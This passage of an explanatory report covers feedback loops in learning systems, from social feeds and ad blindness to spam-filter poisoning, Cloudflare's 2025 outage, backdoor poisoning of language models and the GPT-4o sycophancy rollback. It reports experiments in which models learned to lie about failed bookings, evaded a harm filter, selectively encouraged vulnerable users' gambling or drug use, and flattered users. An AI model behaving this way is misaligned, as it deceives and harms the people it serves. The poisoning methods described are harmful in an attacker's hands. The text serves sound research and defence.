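Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for what people said they wanted across all tweets, and ranking by it favored political tweets that they said they wanted less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so anyone judging by engagement alone would have concluded that they were satisfied. The effects were modest, though, and the algorithm also made readers slightly happier. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered only one point in time.

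A later study, described in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), found a similar mismatch. It compared the feeds of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) with the personal values they reported in a survey. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, as explaining that the algorithm weights replies much more than likes, although replies make up under 7% of interactions.

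Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause. He said that X gave it a 15-fold boost for friends' posts in July 2026 and that, by his own figure, provocative content then fell by an order of magnitude. X's engineers could identify one predictor and adjust its influence, but a general language model has no separate component for each thing its users might react to, so a similar fault would be harder to isolate.

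Asking users directly improves the proxy but has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Survey answers are also much scarcer than clicks, so a model has less to learn from.

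Northwestern University (2026) reports a different approach, a feed that researchers built to give less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. In a two-month experiment with about 20 million posts, the feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform. So companies have options besides ranking posts by engagement alone and not ranking them at all.

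### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

People also learn from the system. If a search engine shows too many poor ads, its users gradually stop looking at ads, an effect that Google's researchers call ads blindness. Suppose four ads on a page get 100 clicks per 1,000 searches and adding a fifth raises this to 105. If users later become 8% less likely to click, the five ads get only about 97. A week-long A/B test, which compares two versions on random groups of users, would make the fifth ad look like an improvement.

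*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured whether seeing more ads changes how often people click later. Running the test for longer was not enough, because seasons and other updates changed the immediate effect of an extra ad, which could hide the slower change in users. Google therefore added a period after the test in which both groups saw the same version. If people who had seen more ads now clicked less often than the others, the difference had to come from their earlier experience.

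That comparison takes months to produce a result, so the researchers added a second design. They kept a large pool of users on the old version and each day drew a fresh random group from it to see the new version for that day only. They compared this group with users who had seen the new version throughout. Both groups saw the same ads on the same day, but only the users with long exposure had had time to adapt.

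The pool is a holdback group, meaning users whom a company deliberately keeps on an older or simpler version. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a similar group at Facebook that sees none of its thousands of experimental changes, so that Facebook can measure their combined effect over time. Researchers used this group for a nine-year study of advertising.

Google's users adapted along a curve that flattened out. One can write it as:

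$$d(t)=d_{\infty}\left(1-e^{-t/T}\right)$$

Here d(t) is the change in users' willingness to click after t days, d∞ is the eventual change, and T determines how quickly users adapt. The same T fitted ten different changes to the ad system reasonably well. If T were 60 days, a two-week test would measure only about a fifth of the eventual change, and a three-month test nearly four fifths. Google's studies typically lasted about three months.

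Users became more willing to click on ads after seeing good ones and less willing after seeing poor ones. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this effect was large enough to change Google's business decisions. Google cut the number of ads on smartphones by about 50% over two years, which they say benefited both users and the business. They were reporting on their own employer's success, but they also checked that larger changes in the ads produced larger changes in behaviour, which makes a measurement error less likely.

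Developers of general agents could use this method with little change. They might keep 1% of users on a frozen checkpoint for six months while everyone else receives updates, then give both groups the same model for two weeks. If the users who had received updates then checked the agent's work less often than the other group, the updates had probably led them to trust it more. Developers would need a separate test, such as planting known errors in practice tasks, to find out whether that trust was justified.

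A comparison with a holdback group misses changes that affect both groups. Hohnhold and colleagues note that an experiment that randomises users can't capture how advertisers or publishers respond. If a new ranking leads publishers to write angrier posts, people on the old ranking will see those posts too, so the comparison will underestimate the harm. The same would happen if an updated agent changed the code in a project that both groups work on.

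### Could a system learn to change its users?

Google's users changed as a side effect. A model that keeps learning might also come to change people because doing so improves its score. For example, a recommender might be scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. If a user likes sport and politics equally and picks each half the time, even a good prediction is right only 50% of the time. If weeks of sports videos lead this user to pick sport 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 90% without any improvement in the model.

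*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. An ordinary click model usually behaves this way because each update rewards only the prediction it has just made. Training that rewards results over several weeks could favour a model that makes users more predictable. The paper warns that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can lead a system to act on a hidden incentive even when the stated goal stays the same. Its recommender experiment used simulated users.

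*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes testing recommenders before deployment. Developers first train a model to predict how users' preferences change in response to what they see. They then use the model to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences, and compare the result with shifts they consider safe. These safe shifts can be defined by how close users stay to their initial preferences, or to the preferences they would develop if recommendations were random. Developers can also penalise a recommender during training for moving users too far from these reference points. Recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts.

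Those results also come from simulated users. The method could in principle learn from real data, but developers cannot observe preferences directly, so they can only check whether the model predicts behaviour correctly. Both papers show that the mechanism works under stated assumptions, but neither shows that a deployed recommender has learned to manipulate anyone. The assumptions are more plausible for an agent that developers reward for the outcome of a long relationship with a user.

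### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Field experiments have found smaller effects than many people feared. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Clementson recounts that this changed what users saw but did not measurably change several political attitudes over three months. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, rather than being led there step by step by recommendations, as many people had expected. This suggests that those viewers were looking for such channels.

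An experiment on X did find a change in political opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. There were 4,965 participants, according to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*. It reports that those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Their party identification did not measurably change.

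Switching the algorithm off did not produce a matching shift back in users' views. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to. This may help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had already used algorithmic feeds before the experiment began. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the earlier experiments could not show whether that exposure had already shaped participants' views. Other explanations are possible because the platforms, years and algorithms all differed.

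Continually updated agents will probably change some of their users' opinions and habits, by amounts that vary between products and are often too small to detect. These changes may persist after a rollback, because users keep the habits they formed and the accounts they followed. To measure such effects, developers would need to randomly assign new users from their first day, because much of the change has already happened by the time people have used the agent for a year.

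## Spam and bot filters, whose opponents write part of the training data

An abuse filter decides whether an email, an account or a web request is legitimate. The publishers who adapted to Facebook's ranking wanted readers and were not trying to defeat the model, but spammers and fraudsters earn nothing unless they get past the filter. They can change what they send, and because the filter trains on recent traffic and users' reports, they can also feed it misleading training data.

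### Why filters go out of date

Phishing pages imitate real login pages to steal passwords. Criminals keep redesigning them, so a classifier that detects them needs new examples all the time, whereas one that recognises cats can train on the same photographs for decades. According to *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, a 2018 post about Google's filters, 97% of the malicious attachments that Gmail blocked on a given day differed from those it had blocked the day before. The new ones were mostly variations on recent attacks, so a filter that trained regularly and generalised well could still catch them.

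*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes Facebook's contest with attackers as a cycle of attack, detection, defence and mutation. In one round, phishers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines, and Facebook filtered out the text. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook responded by using spam reports and the network addresses the messages came from, which forced the attackers to work through networks of hijacked computers.

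Attackers can reword a message at almost no cost, but they have to pay for new network addresses. Stein and colleagues therefore choose signals for how expensive they are to fake as well as how much they improve accuracy. Facebook's *Fighting Abuse @Scale 2019* (2019) describes a later method based on the same idea, which judges an account by its position in the social network because attackers find that hard to imitate.

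A quick response can matter more than an accurate one. Facebook's system detected one phishing attack only in its eighth hour, and until then the attackers used each batch of stolen accounts to steal more. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Facebook's engineers could therefore load new models without restarting any servers, and some programs added training data at least once a second.

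### Labels from people who want the filter to fail

Late clicks are eventually logged, but many abuse labels never arrive. The post on Google's filters shows two gushing app reviews that are both real, though readers can't tell whether either is fake. Users also disagree about what spam is. Many Gmail users report newsletters they once signed up for, so in 2015 Google gave them an easy way to unsubscribe, which made the remaining spam reports more informative.

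The filter's own decisions also limit which posts humans label. Databricks' *Adversarial Drifts, Model Monitoring, and Feedback Loops* (2022), a set of conference slides, points out that reviewers see only a biased sample of posts. Suppose a filter approves 95,000 of 100,000 posts, removes 4,000 and sends 1,000 uncertain cases to reviewers. Engineers then test a new filter that correctly catches 500 scams among the approved posts. The log records those 500 posts as acceptable, so the new filter appears to make 500 mistakes.

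Facebook got around this by letting a small group of users receive friend requests that its filter had classified as unwanted, and engineers checked whether people rejected them. This exposes those users to some abuse, which is tolerable for friend requests, but it would not be tolerable to let through an agent's attempt to delete a database.

User reports supply many more labels than trained moderators do, but the labels are less reliable. The Trust & Safety Professional Association notes that people have manipulated reports to get innocent users into trouble. *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Elie Bursztein of Google, describes advanced spam groups reporting huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam" to shift what Gmail's classifier treats as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

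Spammers can distort a filter's training data by submitting many false reports. Suppose 300 recipients report an email as spam, while a spammer's 500 accounts each mark 20 copies as legitimate. Spam reports then make up only 300 of the 10,300 reports, or 3%. If the filter counts one report per account, the share rises to 37.5%. If it also gives new accounts a tenth of the normal weight, and all the spammer's accounts are new, the share rises to 86%. Facebook used both kinds of defence, limiting how often people could report and considering each reporter's reputation.

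Attackers can also use feedback to harm someone else. In 2017 a group on the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein warns against letting such feedback trigger a penalty directly. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it, since attackers sometimes add fake likes to an innocent person's posts to get that person punished. An agent that learns from ratings would have the same weakness. For example, a software company could organise bad ratings for every answer that recommends a rival's product.

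Checking who reported a message as spam doesn't help when the report is honest. In a 2008 experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also stopped chosen victims from receiving particular emails. Ordinary users would have correctly labeled the attack messages as spam, but the filter learned from the messages' content to block legitimate mail.

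### Making an attack slower and more expensive

Bursztein recommends three checks on training. Engineers should limit how many examples any one user or network address can contribute. They should run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on its decisions, to see how much has changed. They should also keep a golden dataset, a trusted collection of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify well before launch. If this collection includes old attacks, it also guards against forgetting. Freeman's *You Can't Just Turn the Crank* lists forgetting among the practical problems of fighting abuse.

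Secrecy slows attackers down. Bursztein advises companies to give as little feedback as possible about why something failed, and to delay whatever feedback they give. Facebook sometimes hid suspected phishers' messages from everyone except the phishers themselves, who had no reason to change their methods until they noticed that nobody was responding.

A developer can't hide a public language model's answers in this way, because an attacker can open another account and ask. But it can wait before training on a session, for example for two weeks, and discard sessions from any account it has banned in the meantime. None of these measures stops a determined attacker. Per-account limits, for instance, have helped create black markets where people buy accounts and network addresses in bulk.

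### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Constant pressure to respond quickly also affects how companies release updates. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product includes a machine-learning model that scores every request on whether it seems to come from a person or a program. A feature file lists the traits of a request that the model considers. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network to keep up with new bots.

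Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) traces the outage to a routine change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The program that built the feature file queried the columns of a table without specifying which database the table was in. Before the change, the query returned columns from only one database. The new permissions made a second, underlying copy of the table visible, so the query returned duplicate rows and the program wrote them into the file.

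The software that used the file reserved memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, so the limit had seemed generous, but the new file exceeded it. According to the post-mortem, the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit, since going from 60 features to over 200 means more than tripling. On the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the excess caused an error that the code didn't handle, so the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

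The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with bot-blocking rules blocked many real people. This is closer to how a learning system usually fails after a bad update, because the software still runs but produces wrong output.

Diagnosis was slow partly because the failure came and went. Engineers were gradually rolling out the permission change across a cluster of database machines. Every five minutes, the query ran on one of these machines and produced a bad file if the machine had been changed or a good file if it hadn't, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. This looked like an attack, and the team had been worrying about a recent series of very large ones. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down.

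An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors. The team spent much of the next hour and a half on a storage service that was failing because of the crashes. It did not stop the creation and distribution of new feature files until 14:24. It then sent out an earlier, working file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Everything was back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

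Cloudflare said it would check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input, add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network, keep error reports from using up computing resources, and review how each part of its traffic software handles errors. ThousandEyes' *Internet Report Cloudflare Outage November 18 2025* notes that another outage followed on 5 December.

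Cloudflare rolled out the permission change in stages, but it sent the affected file to its whole network at once, so the staging didn't protect customers and even made the fault harder to recognise. Companies tend to reserve their most careful checks for changes they think of as releases. A file that refreshes 288 times a day doesn't feel like a release, but it could stop the network as effectively as a new version of the software. If Cloudflare had sent each file to 1% of its machines and waited a minute before sending it to the rest, most of the network would probably have escaped the crash.

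Fast updates can have their own checks. Facebook's system automatically checked the form of each new rule before loading it. Its engineers could also try new models on a copy of some live traffic, where a slow or broken model wouldn't affect users.

The developer of a general agent could make Cloudflare's mistake by testing every checkpoint for hours while sending new tool lists or standing instructions to all users immediately. But it has less reason to hurry than Cloudflare had. No one changes a programming language overnight to evade a coding agent, so delaying an update by a day for testing does little harm. Only the filters that detect misuse of the agent face opponents who adapt within hours, and the developer can update those filters without changing the agent's weights.

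### How few documents it takes

Language models have hostile contributors too, because they train on text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied this threat in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested how many harmful documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Their trigger made the model produce gibberish.

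The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), or 0.00016%.

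The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that is more like an update learned from use. The trigger made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

These results suggest that limiting each customer to a fixed number of sessions would be safer than limiting them to a percentage, because a fixed limit doesn't grow with the product. If an agent trains on ten million sessions a month, a 0.01% limit still allows one customer to supply 1,000 of them. The experiment doesn't show that 250 sessions would be enough to corrupt an agent, though. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in fairly small models, and they didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the safety training that follows.

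General damage to a model does depend on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are fitted numbers. A simple theory predicts that a equals 2, because a little poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and near the best possible weights, the error grows with the square of that distance. Removing 90% of the poison would then reduce the damage a hundredfold.

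The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues explain this with a model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information, so training that ignores extreme examples loses some of it. This model gives exponents below 2, though they present its link to real language models as a hypothesis. If the exponent a were 1, removing 90% of the poison would reduce the damage only tenfold.

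An attacker on the open web must also get past the developer's data filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated harmful comments on web pages and estimated that they would reach the final training data on about 0.13% of all pages. The filters removed most pages with comments, at nearly the same rate whether the comments were harmful or ordinary. They selected for text quality, and well-written poison passes that test about as often as other text.

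The poison also had less effect after further training on clean data. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. After training on clean examples of helpful conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models may therefore be less vulnerable to this kind of attack once developers have finished training them. An agent that keeps learning from users doesn't have the same protection, because new poison can arrive after the clean training.

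### Poisoning a model with ratings

Users can influence a model that learns from their ratings without writing any training documents. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only send prompts and rate the answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them supplied by the attacker, who wanted the model to treat an invented animal as real. On two-choice questions, the model chose the false answer 65% of the time, up from 5%.

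The number of bad ratings again mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 malicious ratings to about 10,000 ordinary ones raised how often the model chose the false story from 34% to 73%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have approved the update.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the usual amounts of poisoned ratings, it returned to what it had known about animals and news. Even when an attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. But with just 200 malicious ratings, the model used an unsafe way of connecting to a website in 60% of its answers to coding questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen something a model already knows how to do than teach it a new fact.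 That would be a problem for coding agents, which have seen plenty of insecure code. Commercial systems may have safeguards that these experiments on small open models lacked.

### What a trusted test set can miss

A golden dataset works well for spam because a spammer wants to get a lot of mail through the filter, and a representative sample will show the change in what the filter lets through. But a backdoor may affect only one prompt in a billion, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary tests and find nothing wrong. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that remove suspicious examples before training, reduce their influence during training, or examine the finished model using a small clean dataset.

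Rewriting the training text with another model also removes some poison. Graf and colleagues found that this eliminated the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims intended to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting is meant to preserve a text's meaning, including any false claims it makes.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A model that keeps learning may therefore lose an old backdoor, but its new training data can also contain new poisoned examples. An attacker might spread these over many updates, so that each checkpoint differs only slightly from the previous one. Comparing new checkpoints with one from several months earlier would make a gradual change easier to see.

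Developers also need records of which data went into each update. If they discover in June that an account that first contributed in March is hostile, the records let them return to the last checkpoint from before March and retrain without that account's data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists tracing the origin of data and updating models securely among the problems that still need research.

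## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, trained partly on user ratings

Microsoft's Tay is an early example of users getting a chatbot to behave badly, but it is weak evidence about models that learn from use. Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 and promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, after people on Twitter got it to post racist and sexist messages, and apologised on 25 March, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) explains that users could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever text came with it. At least part of the abuse was therefore repetition, which requires no learning.

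OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a much better documented case, and the users whose ratings shaped it meant no harm. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

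### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night it changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
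| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account of what went wrong |

The system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. Changing it was the quickest remedy because it didn't require changing the model's weights. Restoring the earlier checkpoint took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched models.

The checkpoint that OpenAI restored had problems too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the April version was known internally as HH and that the rollback restored a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, but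 OpenAI went no further back because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. When a fault has built up over several updates, reversing only the latest one leaves part of it in place.

### How several improvements produced flattery

To make a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

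The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

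A simplified reward shows how this can happen:

$$R=(1-w)\,q+w\,u$$

Here R is the total reward for an answer, q is its score on the existing signals, u is the rating that users would give it, and w is the weight placed on ratings. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer has a q of 0.8 and a u of 0.4, while a flattering one has a q of 0.6 and a u of 0.8. If ratings count for 30%, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.68 against 0.66. If the model also remembers earlier conversations, it can make its praise more personal. Suppose this raises the flattering answer's rating to 0.9. Its reward is then 0.69, which is higher than the frank answer's. The memory feature would have done no harm by itself, because with no weight on ratings the frank answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6.

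These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones. A small change in the reward can have a large effect on behaviour, because once flattery is rewarded slightly more than frankness, each round of training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the update's changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI also said it had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

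### Good test results and a doubtful team

OpenAI had tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

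The company also A/B tested candidate versions on a small number of users. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had been partly trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to do well on a test that counted them, whether or not its answers had improved.

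OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought this model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that this hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review, but the warning sounds much clearer in the employees' account.

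OpenAI then had to decide whether to trust the favorable measurements or a few people's contrary impressions. It released the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, announce even subtle updates, and give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. These changes were sensible, but they depend on the company's willingness to act on a bad result when usage figures are good. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising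 daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Ratings as a proxy

Like the engagement metrics that Facebook and Twitter used, user ratings can rise while the product gets worse, because people can only rate what they notice. Still, a thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A chatbot also has more ways to please people than a feed recommender does. The recommender chooses among other people's posts, whereas a chatbot can write new praise for each user and adapt it to what they have just said.

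Flattery is also harder to measure than clicks because a conversation often has no agreed correct answer. If someone writes that they were right to leave their job, agreeing might be kind, accurate or reckless, depending on facts the model may not have. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that researchers measured sycophancy in five main ways but had not tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

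### Learning to exploit 2% of users

Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation that training on user feedback can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on them. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

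Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low scores when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

The researchers then changed the mix of users so that, in conversations resembling therapy, only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use. The model could read notes on each user, and the notes described that 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged these users' harmful habits and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

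Such a small group can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. Suppose encouragement raises the score by three points with an exploitable user and lowers it by three with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average score by 2.88 points, while encouraging only the exploitable 2% would raise it by 0.06. Training therefore favours a model that can tell the two groups apart.

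The model could use almost any clue to tell exploitable users from the others. In one variant, half the users were exploitable, and the only difference in the notes was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. In another variant, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

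Two kinds of safeguard failed or helped only partly:

- **Adding safety examples.** The researchers mixed standard safety data into every round. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell very little. The model did score better on safety benchmarks, so a developer might have believed that the problem was solved.
- **Filtering the conversations.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter's instructions had stated that hiding an error was deception.

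The change also often didn't show up in scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched the original model's. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment has limits. The users were simulated, the booking tool failed every time, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. Williams and colleagues present the results as evidence that this behaviour can emerge, not of how often it does. But the mechanism requires only a few users who reward bad answers and some way for the model to recognise them, and a chatbot with memory has plenty of information about the people it talks to. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, since the model usually has no information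 about them.

Separate adapters for each customer would stop one customer's bad data from affecting others, but they could make this problem worse. Williams and colleagues expect stronger effects if each user has a separately trained model, because the model could adapt fully to that person's weaknesses. For an agent, part of the remedy is to check what happened instead of asking the user. For example, an airline's records show whether a flight was booked, however pleased the customer is. This remedy doesn't work for advice about a marriage, because there is no such record to check.

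### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy has persisted since GPT-4o, but its frequency varies greatly among recent models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement, in which a model went along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified, ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but not the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5.

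Rates near zero suggest that developers can train a model to resist this pressure, at least in a single reply. But all 14 models became more sycophantic when they received a short profile of the user beforehand. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. On average, the models also agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when they seemed open to it. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

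Researchers still disagree about how much of this comes from human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between answers, and found only a weak preference for agreement, often in cases where the user was right. The preference varied between datasets. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, recruited annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's ratings resemble the Arena votes more closely, since both come from people judging answers to their own questions, so the weak overall preference does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's explanation.

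Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure towards sycophancy. The same researchers asked a model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded agreement, and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with criteria that emphasised each of 20 such values, and again with criteria that favoured the opposite. Inappropriate agreement was higher with the criteria that emphasised the values, and the gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points at step 1,000, when it was still growing. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

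Some sycophancy is present before any feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Every base model, trained only to predict text, shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly did not abandon a correct answer because the user objected, but every model with later training did. Removing ratings from the reward would therefore not eliminate sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that feedback training strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational, so it is unclear whether the reward or the training method is responsible.

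### A single release, reversed within days

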